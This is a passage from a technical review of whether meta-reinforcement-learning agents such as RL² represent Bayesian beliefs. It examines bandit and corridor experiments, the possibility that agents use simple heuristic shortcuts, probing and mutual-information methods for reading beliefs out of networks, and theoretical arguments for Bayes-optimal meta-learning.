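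The tasks don't require such a representation. The exact belief in the corridor has only three possible values, so a memory with three settings can match it perfectly. One could call these settings beliefs or, equally well, instructions to "keep looking", "go left" and "go right". Alver and Precup chose two-task environments because they thought informative experiments required this simplicity. It makes the behaviour easy to interpret, but it removes the cases in which a belief and a simple instruction would differ.

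### A rule that needs no network state

The experiments show that information about the goal carries over from one episode to the next, because otherwise the agent would have to search again. But in these two tasks, something other than the network state could carry it.

The two-state bandit controller keeps an arm after a reward and switches after a failure, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. According to *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024), the rule goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who proposed it as an early algorithm for bandit problems. In Alver and Precup's bandit, it earns a reward half the time on the first pull and every time on the nine pulls after that. Its average total is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, the same as for RL² and RL¹.

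To follow this rule, an agent needs only its last action and last reward, and the network receives both as inputs. In the bandit, these inputs must carry over from one episode to the next, because each pull is a separate episode and the agent would otherwise never see a reward. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for simple programs that play two-armed bandits and finds a version of win-stay, lose-shift whose memory never changes, so the whole strategy is in its rule for choosing an arm. RL¹ could therefore score 9.5 even if its network state were reset after every pull and it were not told the task.

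A similar rule solves the corridor. The agent keeps walking in the direction of its last action and turns round if it reaches an end without a reward, which produces the search. In Alver and Precup's formulation, the end of the first episode is an ordinary transition back to the start, so the agent receives its start position together with its last action and the reward of 10. That action was a step towards the goal, so if the agent keeps repeating it, it walks straight there.

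There is no evidence that the trained RL² agents used these shortcuts, but the experiment does not rule them out. One control would be a third agent whose network state is reset at the start of each episode and whose observations never include the task label. If it did as well as the other two, the scores would not be evidence about network states. Experimenters could also insert a few steps with empty inputs between episodes, so that the last action and reward were no longer available when the agent had to choose. To succeed, the network would then have to store at least one bit.

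### Does the hypothesis explain published failures?

Several puzzling results from other studies, which Alver and Precup argue their view explains, give that view little support independent of the two experiments.

Humplik and colleagues gave a recurrent agent a separate belief network, trained to predict the task. Alver and Precup report that this did not change the agent's final qualitative behaviour, which they explain by saying that the agent already had its own state estimator. However, Humplik and colleagues found that the belief network generally improved performance. In four harder environments, the agent whose belief network learned to predict the task description outperformed every agent without such supervision, including one that was essentially RL². This suggests that the recurrent agents' own summaries of their experience could have been better, at least after the same amount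 of training.

Another case is the poor performance of RL² when rewards are sparse. Alver and Precup attribute this to the agent being unable to update its belief about the task without an immediate reward. But a missing reward can be decisive evidence, as it is at the empty end of their own corridor. They cite their own 2020 study, in which RL² was the only algorithm they managed to train on sparse-reward games at all. It did badly on those games when trained on too few levels, and in some cases learned nothing when trained only on hard levels. These are difficulties in training the network, and they would arise whatever the network had to store.

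An experiment by Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, fits the hypothesis better. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to reach goals that were always on its right, then tested it with goals on its left. The RL² agent had solved the original task very quickly, but now it walked the wrong way. Alver and Precup point out that an agent cannot form the correct belief about a task that was never among its possibilities, but an agent that had merely learned to walk to the right would fail too. The ant also walked more slowly than before, which Houthooft and colleagues take as a sign that the agent registers the unexpected rewards. Its behaviour thus depended on the rewards it received during the test, though a simple reaction to low reward could also have slowed it down.

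Alver and Precup give the same explanation for the weak results of RL² on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They say that RL² fails even in the simplest mode because it did not train on the test tasks. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes this mode as a single type of task, such as pushing an object, with new object and goal positions at test time. In the paper's updated version, RL² generalises best of the three methods in this mode. It does worse in the modes with new types of task. After training on ten types, it succeeded on 86.9% of the training tasks but only 35.8% of the test tasks. *Meta-World+* (2025) likewise finds that current methods struggle less with new positions than with new types of task. Unfamiliar tasks are therefore a plausible cause of failure in the harder modes, but any learned strategy may fail on such tasks.

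The remaining case is Alchemy, a game in which an agent uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. The rules for what the potions do change from one game to the next. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) compared trained agents with an ideal observer that maintains an exact belief over the possible rules. The ideal observer scored 284.4, while the better agent, which used a transformer for memory, scored 156.2. A hand-written strategy that applies potions at random until a stone reaches its top value scored 145.7. The agent did no better in a version without images or movement, so difficulty with seeing or handling the objects does not explain its low score.

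Alver and Precup reply that Alchemy is too complex for the agent to learn an accurate state estimator. They may be right, but their hypothesis then fits both success and failure, because any failure can be explained by an inaccurate belief. The analysis by Wang, King and colleagues is more informative because it separates how well the agent searches from how well it uses what it finds. For each game, they calculated how uncertain an ideal observer would still be after seeing the results of the agent's actions. If little uncertainty remains but the agent still plays badly, it has gathered the evidence and failed to use it.

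### Bandits that separate the candidates

In the dependent bandit where p can take any value between 0 and 1, a single outcome is no longer enough to determine which arm is better. Win-stay, lose-shift uses only the latest outcome, which favours arm 1 with probability p, whichever arm the agent pulled. The next pull therefore earns a reward with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 2/3 on average.

A Bayesian agent pulls the arm that most of the outcomes so far favour. After one outcome, it makes the same choice as win-stay, lose-shift. After two, either the outcomes agree and it again makes the same choice, or they cancel out and both arms are equally good. The two strategies first differ in expected reward on the fourth pull. Half the time, all three earlier outcomes favour the same arm, which then gives a reward with probability 4/5. Otherwise, two of the three favour one arm, which gives a reward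 with probability 3/5. The Bayesian agent's expected reward on the fourth pull is therefore 0.70.

| Pull | Win-stay, lose-shift | Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Total over 10 pulls | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Total over 100 pulls | 66.5 | 73.8 |

The totals differ by only a third of a reward over 10 pulls, the length of Alver and Precup's trials. An agent's total varies by about two rewards from trial to trial, so the average of 100 test trials has a standard error of about 0.2, and such a test could easily miss the difference. Longer trials make the difference easier to detect, but individual choices are more informative than totals.

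After two wins and then a loss on arm 1, a win-stay, lose-shift agent switches to arm 2. The Bayesian agent stays, because it estimates the probability of reward as 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Experimenters can feed this sequence to the network as a prepared history, instead of waiting for it to occur, and record the next choice. Because the history is the same each time, chance differences in rewards can't affect the result.

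An agent can pass this test without weighing all its evidence equally, for example by keeping a running average in which recent outcomes count for more. Suppose each outcome scores +1 if it favours arm 1 and −1 if it favours arm 2, and the average starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards each new score. After win, win, loss on arm 1, the average is 0.06, so this agent also stays. After ten wins and two losses, it is −0.03, so the agent switches. A Bayesian agent would stay, with an expected payoff of 11/14, or about 0.79, for arm 1. Long runs of wins followed by a few losses can therefore distinguish an agent that gradually forgets from one that weighs all outcomes equally.

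Fitting a standard learning rule to the agent's choices is a riskier way to tell these possibilities apart. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fits Q-learning, which updates an action's estimated value after each reward, to the choices of a simulated Bayesian agent. With constant learning rates, the fitted model shows a bias towards good news and confirmation, although the agent's inference is unbiased. This happens because a Bayesian agent adjusts its estimates less and less as evidence accumulates, which a constant rate cannot reproduce.

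A trained network could plausibly be following a simple rule. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) studies recurrent networks that learn to play two-armed bandits with limited resources, and suggests that such limits may explain why people use seemingly suboptimal strategies. An artificial agent with a small network or a short training run may learn a rule of thumb for similar reasons.

None of these tests rules out an agent that stores only d, the difference between the two counts.

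### Corridors in which uncertainty lasts

Moving the goal between episodes is a natural way to make the corridor harder, but the goal must already move during training. If it never did, an agent with the right beliefs about its training tasks would give a move zero probability. When the agent then found the old location empty, Bayes' rule would not prescribe any new belief, so no reaction would count as wrong.

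Suppose the goal switches ends with probability 0.1 after each episode. An agent that has just found the goal on the left should start the next episode believing with probability 0.9 that it is still there. The agent should therefore go left, but so would one that returns to the last known location. To tell them apart, the experimenter can cut some episodes short before the agent reaches either end. The belief that the goal is on the left then falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and 0.76 over successive episodes, while a remembered location stays the same.

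A signpost makes this change visible. Suppose each end is five steps from the start, and the agent can take two extra steps to read a signpost that shows where the goal is. Going to the wrong end first adds ten steps, so guessing adds an expected 1.0 step in the first episode after the discovery, 1.8 in the second and 2.4 in the third. If the earlier episodes gave it no new evidence, the agent should ignore the signpost in the first two and read it in the third. A stored instruction to go left would not produce this pattern, but a memory of the last sighting and the number of episodes since then could, as in the example of the machine and its last inspection. The test therefore shows that the agent is sensitive to uncertainty, but not how the network encodes it.

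An agent can also remain uncertain about the goal's location during an episode. Suppose the goal stays put but gives a reward on only half of the agent's visits, and the episode continues until it does. After one unrewarded visit to the left end, the probability that the goal is there falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two more it falls to 1/9. Stepping away and back takes two steps, while crossing the corridor takes ten. A Bayes-optimal agent would consider these distances and should make more attempts before crossing a longer corridor. An agent following the rule of turning round at every unrewarded end would cross after its first attempt.

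Some existing tasks are like this. In one by Humplik and colleagues, a rolling robot looks for an invisible target in a square. It receives a reward of 1 or 0 on every second step, and the chance of a 1 rises as the robot gets closer, up to a maximum of 0.5. A single reward gives little information about the distance, let alone the direction, so the agent has to combine many of them.

How an agent searches can also be informative. Humplik and colleagues compared their agent with PEARL on a task that required finding a target on a semicircle. Their agent covered as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode and avoided the parts it had already searched. PEARL draws one possible task from its estimated distribution and acts for a while as if that task were the real one, so it tried one location per episode until it hit the target. PEARL has an explicit estimate of the task distribution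 but uses it less well, so an inefficient search does not prove that an agent lacks a belief.

### The pattern in recent studies

Researchers still use the language of belief to describe agents that search and then exploit. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that switches from exploring to exploiting when it considers its information-seeking sufficient. This fits an ideal agent with an explicit belief, but an agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift switches as soon as it receives a reward, without assessing whether it has enough information.

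Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, use this pattern to argue that agents can learn to explore from reward alone, without a curiosity bonus. They adapted a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the values of actions in bandits and in small gridworlds with a goal and several holes. The agent faced the same gridworld for 30 episodes on average. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, it scored 0.67. Its memory was a verbatim record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, up to 1,024 tokens long. Shortening the record to 64 tokens reduced the score to about zero. The agent may compute something like a belief from this record each time it acts, but it carries only the record from step to step.

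Rentschler and Roberts also show where the agent spent its time in one gridworld, over ten trials. In the first three episodes it often fell into holes and never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, it reached the goal and rarely fell into a hole. But it spent 73% of its steps in the starting cell and the cell next to it, and only 2% at the goal, so its route was far from direct. They acknowledge that in other trials the agent sometimes never found the goal, sometimes found it early by chance and stopped exploring, and sometimes wasted its time running into walls.

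Rentschler and Roberts's most surprising result came from agents trained to maximise only the reward of the current episode. This training does not reward gathering information for later episodes, yet in bandits these agents explored about as well as the others. In the gridworld they scored 0.41, compared with 0.67 for the others. Rentschler and Roberts hypothesise that the model's value estimates vary with the details of the record, almost as if it drew them at random from the range of plausible rewards. This would resemble Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. If this is correct, an agent can move from varied to consistent choices without having learned to value information.

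*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested RL² on tasks with a computable Bayes-optimal return. One task, which separates searching from exploiting, has eleven arms. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh, the "oracle", gives at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which arm gives 5. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but then failed to use this information consistently, so its first move alone would have suggested a sensible plan that it did not reliably carry out.

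Kuo and colleagues' other results are more favourable to RL². It came close to the Bayes-optimal return in a noisy version of the corridor, where a cart has to find one of two hidden goals and each reward is a distorted measurement of the cart's distance from the goal. It also came close in the easier versions of the Tiger problem, a classic POMDP in which one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but what it hears is sometimes wrong.

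No rule based on the last sound alone could do well in the tiger task. If the sounds are right 80% of the time, an agent that opens a door after a single sound gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, before subtracting the penalty for listening. The expected reward for opening a door is positive only if the agent is more than about 91% sure, which takes at least two more sounds from one side than from the other. RL² must therefore have combined several observations. While the tiger stays behind the same door, the agent only needs to track the difference between the two counts. That difference also determines the exact belief, because a lead of two sounds always means odds of 16 to 1, however many sounds the agent has heard.

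## Can the belief be read out of the network's activity?

An agent that solves the Tiger problem could behave identically whether it stores the list of sounds it has heard, how many more came from one side than the other, or the probability that the tiger is on the left. Researchers therefore also record the network's state while the agent acts and test how well a separate model, called a probe, can predict the belief from it.

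### How a probing experiment works

The experimenter has to know the rules of the environment in order to compute the belief that the agent's history supports. The experiment then has five steps:

1. Fix the agent's weights, so that the same history always leads to the same network state.
2. Let the agent act for many episodes, and record the history and the network state at every step (in an LSTM, both the hidden units and the cell units).
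3. Apply Bayes' rule to each history, using the true transition and observation probabilities, to get the exact belief at that step.
4. On some of the episodes, fit a probe that takes the network state as input and outputs an estimate of the belief.
5. Score the probe on the remaining episodes, for example by R², the share of the variation in the belief that its estimates explain.

If the environment states are continuous, the experimenter can use a particle filter for the third step. After each action, the filter moves each sampled state according to the transition rule, weights it by the probability of the new observation given that state, and redraws the samples in proportion to their weights.

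### The true state and the posterior are different targets

A probe is easier to train on the true environment state than on the belief, because the simulator already contains the true state. The two targets differ only when the history leaves the true state uncertain. For example, once an agent in the corridor has found the goal on the right, the true side is "right" and the belief is (0, 1), so the targets agree. In the easy dependent bandit, where p is 0.9 or 0.1, the belief that arm 1 is the better arm is 0.9 after a single reward from it. A probe for the better arm can then be right in at most 90% of such cases, even if the agent's belief is exactly correct.

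The agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) have a GRU memory. Each agent sees its own state, one of three possibilities, only at the first step, and the agents then exchange messages. A linear probe identified an agent's own state correctly at all ten steps. Its accuracy for the other agent's state rose from 0.334, which is chance, at the first step to 0.999 after two rounds of messages. The agents clearly remember what they saw and were told. But the probe would be expected to score at chance at the first step whether the network represented the other agent's three possible states as equally likely or represented nothing about the other agent.

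A probe trained on true states can still reveal a belief if it outputs probabilities and is trained with a strictly proper scoring rule. Its best output is then the probability of each environment state given the network state, which the experimenter can compare with the exact belief after ambiguous histories. In the dependent bandit where p can take any value, the outcome counts (3, 1) and (13, 11) are a suitable pair to test because they give the same difference d but different exact beliefs.

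Ignoring this distinction can also make an agent look worse than it is. *SkyNet* (2026) trains linear probes to predict features such as the sum of the opponent's hidden cards from the internal states of agents that play a card game. For the baseline agent, R² was not above zero on either of the two hidden-card features, and the paper concludes that this agent discards the information entirely. One version of an agent trained with additional prediction tasks reached modest positive values on both. The probes' targets are the actual values of the cards. If a player's history leaves every value of a hidden card equally likely, even an exact Bayesian can only predict the average, which gives an R² of 0. We therefore can't tell whether the baseline agent has discarded anything without knowing how well the exact belief predicts the same cards.

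### Linear probes, non-linear probes and mutual information

A linear probe estimates each entry of the belief as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network state, plus a constant:

b̂ = Wh + c

Researchers like linear probes because these probes can do little computation of their own. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers, gives another reason, which applies equally to recurrent networks. Under a fixed policy, the probability of any future event F is a linear function of the belief, Σₛ b(s)v(s), where v(s) is the probability of F starting from environment state s. A network that stores the belief in linear form can therefore compute any such probability with one further weighted sum.

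But a network may store the belief in a different form. In the easy bandit, each outcome multiplies the odds by 9, so the logarithm of the odds is proportional to d. A linear probe can therefore recover the log-odds perfectly from a unit that stores d, but not the probability. The best straight line through the probabilities for d from −4 to 4 gives 0.66 at d = 1, instead of the correct 0.90, and an impossible 1.15 at d = 4. Log-odds are a natural format for some recurrent networks. Zhao (2025) shows in *Linear Recurrent Memory in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that when the transitions are deterministic, a linear recurrence can exactly reproduce the belief's logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant.

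A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can find the belief in either format. But because it is more flexible, it may also calculate the belief from activity that only records the history.

Mutual information avoids having to choose a format. It measures how much one learns about the belief by seeing the network state:

I(h; b) = average of log₂ [ p(h, b) / (p(h)p(b)) ]

The result, in bits, is zero if the network state and the belief are independent. It can't exceed the entropy of the belief, which is log₂ N if N different beliefs occur equally often. Any reversible re-encoding of the network state leaves it unchanged. In effect, it measures how much a decoder of unlimited power could recover about the belief. A verbatim record of the history always gets the highest possible score, because the history determines the belief.

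Mutual information is hard to compute for a network with dozens of units, so Lambrechts and colleagues use an estimator called MINE (mutual information neural estimator). MINE trains another network, T, to tell matched pairs, in which h and b come from the same history, from shuffled pairs, in which they come from different ones. For any function T,

I(h; b) ≥ E[T(h, b)] over matched pairs − log E[exp T(h, b)] over shuffled pairs

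Training adjusts T to maximise the right-hand side. Suppose there are two equally common beliefs, each with its own network state. Half of the shuffled pairs then combine one belief with the other's network state, which never happens in the matched pairs. The best T gives these mismatched pairs an extremely low score and gives the others log 2. The average score over matched pairs is then log 2, and the second term is log(½ × 2 + ½ × 0) = 0. The estimate is therefore log 2, or 1 bit.

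### Q-learners in mazes and on mountains

Lambrechts and colleagues applied this method to agents that learn the Q-function with five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, a simplified GRU called the MGU, and two bistable cells, the BRC and nBRC. They trained each network four times per environment, and repeatedly measured its return and the information in its state during training.

In the T-Maze, one of their environments, the agent first sees a sign that shows whether the treasure is in the upper or lower arm. It then walks along a corridor whose cells all look alike and has to turn the right way at the junction. The reward is 4 for reaching the treasure and -0.1 for each collision with a wall. In a stochastic version, 30% of the moves go in a random direction. In the Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In the Varying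 Mountain Hike, the direction it faces is also unknown.

Networks with more information about the belief generally earned more. The table gives the correlations between information and return over all cell types and stages of training:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.64 |
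| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations are hard to interpret on their own. Return and information both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The agent's behaviour also influences the measurement, because the histories come from its current policy. An agent that never leaves the first cell of the deterministic maze only ever has one of two beliefs, so the information can't exceed 1 bit, however good its memory is. The information could therefore rise just because the agent gets further along the corridor.

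In an additional experiment with the GRU, Lambrechts and colleagues sampled histories from policies with different amounts of randomness, including a completely random one. The completely random policy produces the same mix of histories at every stage of training, but the information still rose, so the network itself must have changed. The information was lower for more random policies, but the entropy of the beliefs also varies between policies, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the network tracks the belief less well after unusual histories.

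In the 50-step deterministic maze, the highest possible score is log₂(102) = 6.67 bits, because the maze has 51 non-terminal positions and two possible treasure locations, and an optimal agent visits all 102 combinations equally often. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. In the 100-step maze, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because nothing in the deterministic maze is uncertain. The sign reveals the treasure's location and every move succeeds, so the belief always puts probability 1 on the true environment state. An optimal agent also has only two possible episodes, one for each sign. To reach the ceiling, its network only has to be in a different state at each of the 102 points in these episodes. A verbatim record of the episode would achieve this, as would a step counter combined with a memory of the sign.

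The networks stored more than they needed to choose actions. The agent can see when it has reached the junction, so it only has to remember the sign, which takes one bit, to act optimally. But no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return, probably because these agents learn values as well as actions. Later rewards count for less, so the value of the best action rises from about 1.5 at the start to 4 at the junction, and the agent must keep track of its position to estimate that value accurately.

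The information also rose with training in the stochastic maze and the two mountain environments, which involve real uncertainty. In the Varying Mountain Hike, returns improved sharply as the information rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. But the maximum is not known, so one can't tell how much of the belief these figures represent. They may also be somewhat too high, because the estimator is fitted and scored on the same 10,000 pairs, which allows T to memorise some of them.

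Another experiment gives better evidence against a verbatim record. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four quantities that drift randomly and have no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the information about the useful part of the belief generally rose, while the information about the irrelevant quantities fell. A verbatim record would have kept both. Part of the fall might be because good agents finish the maze sooner, which gives the quantities less time to drift. But in the GRU, the fall continued long after the agent had reached the optimal return. The BRC, however, kept its information about the irrelevant quantity even when there was only one, and with four it failed to learn the task well.

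### Predictive training and later read-outs

Some earlier work had tried to train networks to have belief states. Moreno, Humplik and colleagues (2018) describe "neural belief states", defining a belief state as a statistic of the history that is sufficient for predicting future observations. This definition is broader than the one based on Bayes' rule, because a sufficient statistic need not be a probability distribution, and a complete record of the history would also qualify. Kuo and colleagues continue the predictive approach with agents whose recurrent network learns only to predict observations and rewards, while reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on top of it.

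*Echo of Bayes*, a 2025 workshop paper, studies agents that learn their memory without a model of the environment, and proposes that these memories implement approximate Bayesian inference. In two environments where the experimenter knows the true state but the agent does not, probes of the trained recurrent networks reconstructed distributions that closely matched the true beliefs. Matching whole distributions is better evidence than identifying the true state, because the probe must also get the uncertainty right. The match shows that the network state carries the information needed for the belief, but not necessarily that the network performs the inference, since a flexible probe could do some of it. Kuo and colleagues object similarly to decoding in general, which in their view measures only correlations between representations.

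### The shape of a set of beliefs

A probe's score summarises how well it recovers individual beliefs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) also examined how the beliefs are arranged relative to each other. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol from a small hidden Markov model. Transformers look back over the whole sequence instead of carrying a network state. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between unobserved states and emits a symbol with each move. It is a POMDP without actions or rewards, so a predictor's belief follows the usual update rule.

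One of these models, Mess3, has three unobserved states. A belief about them consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. This triangle and its counterparts for other numbers of states are called simplexes. For Mess3, the exact beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

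Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the three probabilities, and the same fractal appeared. The map has 195 adjustable numbers and can do little more than rotate, stretch and flatten the cloud of activity, so the fine detail must already have been in the activity. A map fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the remaining 80%. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

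A process called RRXOR tests whether the transformer stores more than its prediction of the next symbol. The process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but a predictor that forgets the first can't predict the third. A predictor can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the transformer closely matched those between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

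Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the result to recurrent networks, including LSTMs. A linear map recovered the expected geometry from trained networks, but not from untrained ones, for Mess3 and for two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. In those two cases, the networks represent a short list of numbers that determines the probability of every future sequence, but these numbers are not probabilities of environment states. Shai and colleagues point out that even for ordinary processes, infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data. The geometry therefore shows what the network expects to observe, but it may not identify a single set of environment states that the network's belief is about.

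These networks only predict, and the theoretical reason for expecting a full belief in them does not apply to agents that act for reward. A predictor must keep every distinction that could affect a later symbol. In the dependent bandit, it must therefore distinguish (3, 1) from (13, 11), but an agent that only has to choose the better arm can ignore the difference. Finding the full geometry in such an agent would be informative because its task does not require it.

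A fractal alone is not evidence of belief, because a record of past observations can also form one. AIhub describes memory traces, which are weighted averages of past observations in which each observation counts λ times as much as the one after it. The possible traces can form a fractal called a Sierpiński triangle, and if λ is at most ½, each trace preserves the complete history of observations. Experimenters can check for this possibility by fitting the same linear map to memory traces and testing whether it recovers the exact beliefs equally well.

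A network's activity may also follow a pattern that only resembles the exact beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, reports intermediate fractals in transformers that are related to the optimal belief geometry but distinct from it. The problem is greater when the true beliefs are unknown. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search for simplex shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which found 13 candidates. Such a shape can be an artefact, so Levinson tested whether a point's position within it predicts more than any single feature does. Position had a clear advantage near the corners in three candidates and in the interior in four, which Levinson regards as preliminary evidence.

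### Controls and what they rule out

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for language models to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

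In a two-armed bandit, an experimenter could assign a random number to each of the 64 possible sequences of the last three pulls and outcomes. If a probe recovers these numbers about as well as it recovers the belief, it is flexible enough to construct almost any function of a stored record. High selectivity rules out a probe this flexible, but the network may still hold only a verbatim record. Suppose it had a separate unit for every past outcome, set to +1 for evidence in favour of arm 1 and −1 for evidence against it. A linear probe could sum these units to get d, which gives the exact log-odds in the easy bandit. The same probe would do badly on the random numbers, so its selectivity would be high even though the network had never combined the evidence.

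Network states at neighbouring time steps are often nearly identical, so a probe tested on randomly selected steps can score well by memorising the steps on either side. Splitting the data into training and test sets by episode prevents this. For RL² agents, the split should be by trial, because the task and the network state carry over between episodes within a trial. In a deterministic environment, these splits may still not be enough, since different episodes can have exactly the same history. In the deterministic T-Maze, for example, an optimal agent produces only two distinct episodes, so the held-out episodes would all be copies of those in the training set. The experimenter then has to hold out every episode that shares a given history.

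Histories from other policies help to distinguish the belief from variables that normally correlate with it. An optimal agent in the deterministic T-Maze moves forward at every step, so its position equals the number of steps it has taken. A probe that seems to find the position may therefore be detecting the number of steps instead. If the experimenter makes the agent go back and forth, the two are no longer equal. Similarly, an experimenter can choose the agent's actions in a bandit so that the arm it pulls is no longer the one it believes to be better.

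When a probe's estimate differs from the exact belief, the agent may have a mistaken belief, or the estimate may not reflect anything encoded in the network state. Split-half reliability can help distinguish these cases. The experimenter fits two new probes to separate halves of the training episodes and compares their estimates where the original probe was wrong. If the network state encodes a definite but mistaken belief, both probes should recover it. If the state encodes nothing relevant, the probes' errors will depend more on the episodes each was fitted to, so their estimates will often disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both probes may predict the most common answer even when the state encodes nothing relevant.

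### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe may fail because it is applied to the wrong part of the network. In the RRXOR experiment, Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief geometry from any single layer of the transformer, but found it when they combined the activity of all layers. Similarly, in a recurrent network such as an LSTM, an experimenter who probes only the hidden units could miss information in the cell units.

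A probe may also assume the wrong format, such as a linear encoding of probabilities when the network stores log-odds. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR as well as possible but does not represent the beliefs linearly. A linear probe would fail on this network.

Sometimes a probe fails because of how it was fitted. In *SkyNet*, the probe of the baseline agent had an R² of −1.06 on one hidden feature, a player's true score advantage. Always predicting the average would score about 0, so a score this low shows that the probe relied on patterns that did not hold in the test data. A better probe might or might not have found the information.

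Comparing network states directly is a more reliable way to show that information is missing. If two histories that imply different beliefs lead to exactly the same network state, no probe can distinguish them, and neither can the agent at any later step. Exact matches are unlikely in a network with continuous activity, but an experimenter could look for overlap. In the dependent bandit, this would mean feeding the network many sequences with the counts (3, 1) and many with (13, 11), each in a different order. If the two groups of states overlap so much that a range of flexible probes can't separate them on new sequences, the network has probably lost the information that distinguishes the two beliefs.

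## Does the network update its state as Bayes' rule would?

A probe compares the network state with the belief at each time step separately, but a belief is also defined by how it changes. The same belief, followed by the same action and observation, must always give the same new belief, whatever happened earlier. A probe doesn't test whether the network state changes this way, even if it recovers the exact belief at every step. The decoded beliefs would then follow Bayes' rule because the exact beliefs do, so a network that stored a verbatim record of past actions and observations could also pass the probe test.

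A belief discards more information than a record of observations does. Twenty coin tosses can produce 1,048,576 different sequences but only 21 different numbers of heads. If the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, all sequences with the same number of heads lead to the same belief about that bias, whereas a record distinguishes them. Researchers have therefore compared the network's state transitions with those of an exact Bayesian agent. They test whether histories that imply the same belief bring the network to the same state, and whether its activity changes and settles when the belief does.

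### Why training should lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a fully optimised meta-learner must behave like a Bayesian agent. This is a theoretical reason to expect at least the network's outputs to match a Bayesian agent's.

The argument is simplest for a network that predicts coin tosses. In each training trial, the system draws a coin w with probability p(w), and the network sees the tosses but not w. Its loss is −log π(sequence), where π(sequence) is the probability that it gave to the tosses that occurred. Averaged over all coins, the loss is

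−Σ P(sequence) log π(sequence)

where P(sequence) is the average of P(sequence|w) over all coins, weighted by p(w). This loss is lowest when π equals P. The best prediction of the next toss is then a sum over all coins:

π(next | past) = Σ P(next | past, w) P(w | past)

The best predictor behaves as if it weighted each coin's prediction by that coin's posterior probability, which is the belief about the coin. It does so even though the training objective does not include a posterior.

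The posterior comes from the training data. Suppose all biases are equally likely, and consider only the training trials that begin with heads, tails, heads. Some coins produce this sequence more often than others, so they make up a larger share of these trials, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The next toss is heads in three fifths of these trials. A network that learns this frequency makes the Bayesian prediction.

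The same reasoning extends to agents that act. Among trials with the same history, each task appears in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average return after an action equals the return a Bayesian agent would expect. But this return also depends on the agent's later actions, and the best policy is unknown when training starts. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with random actions and gradually favouring those with the highest estimated value, so that the estimates and the policy improve together.

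The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The network can represent the optimal strategy, which requires enough memory to separate all histories that call for different outputs.
- Training uses enough sampled trials and actually reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".
- The network begins every trial in the same state, so that its starting state carries no information about the task.
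- The histories at test time resemble those in training. After a longer or unfamiliar history, the output depends on how well the network generalises.

Whether an agent becomes Bayes-optimal also depends on how its training experience is generated. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) deliberately changed this process and obtained agents that are not Bayes-optimal. For example, an agent becomes risk-seeking if its training environment contains a second agent that anticipates its plans and helps them succeed. Its choices then depend on how much the return varies as well as on its average.

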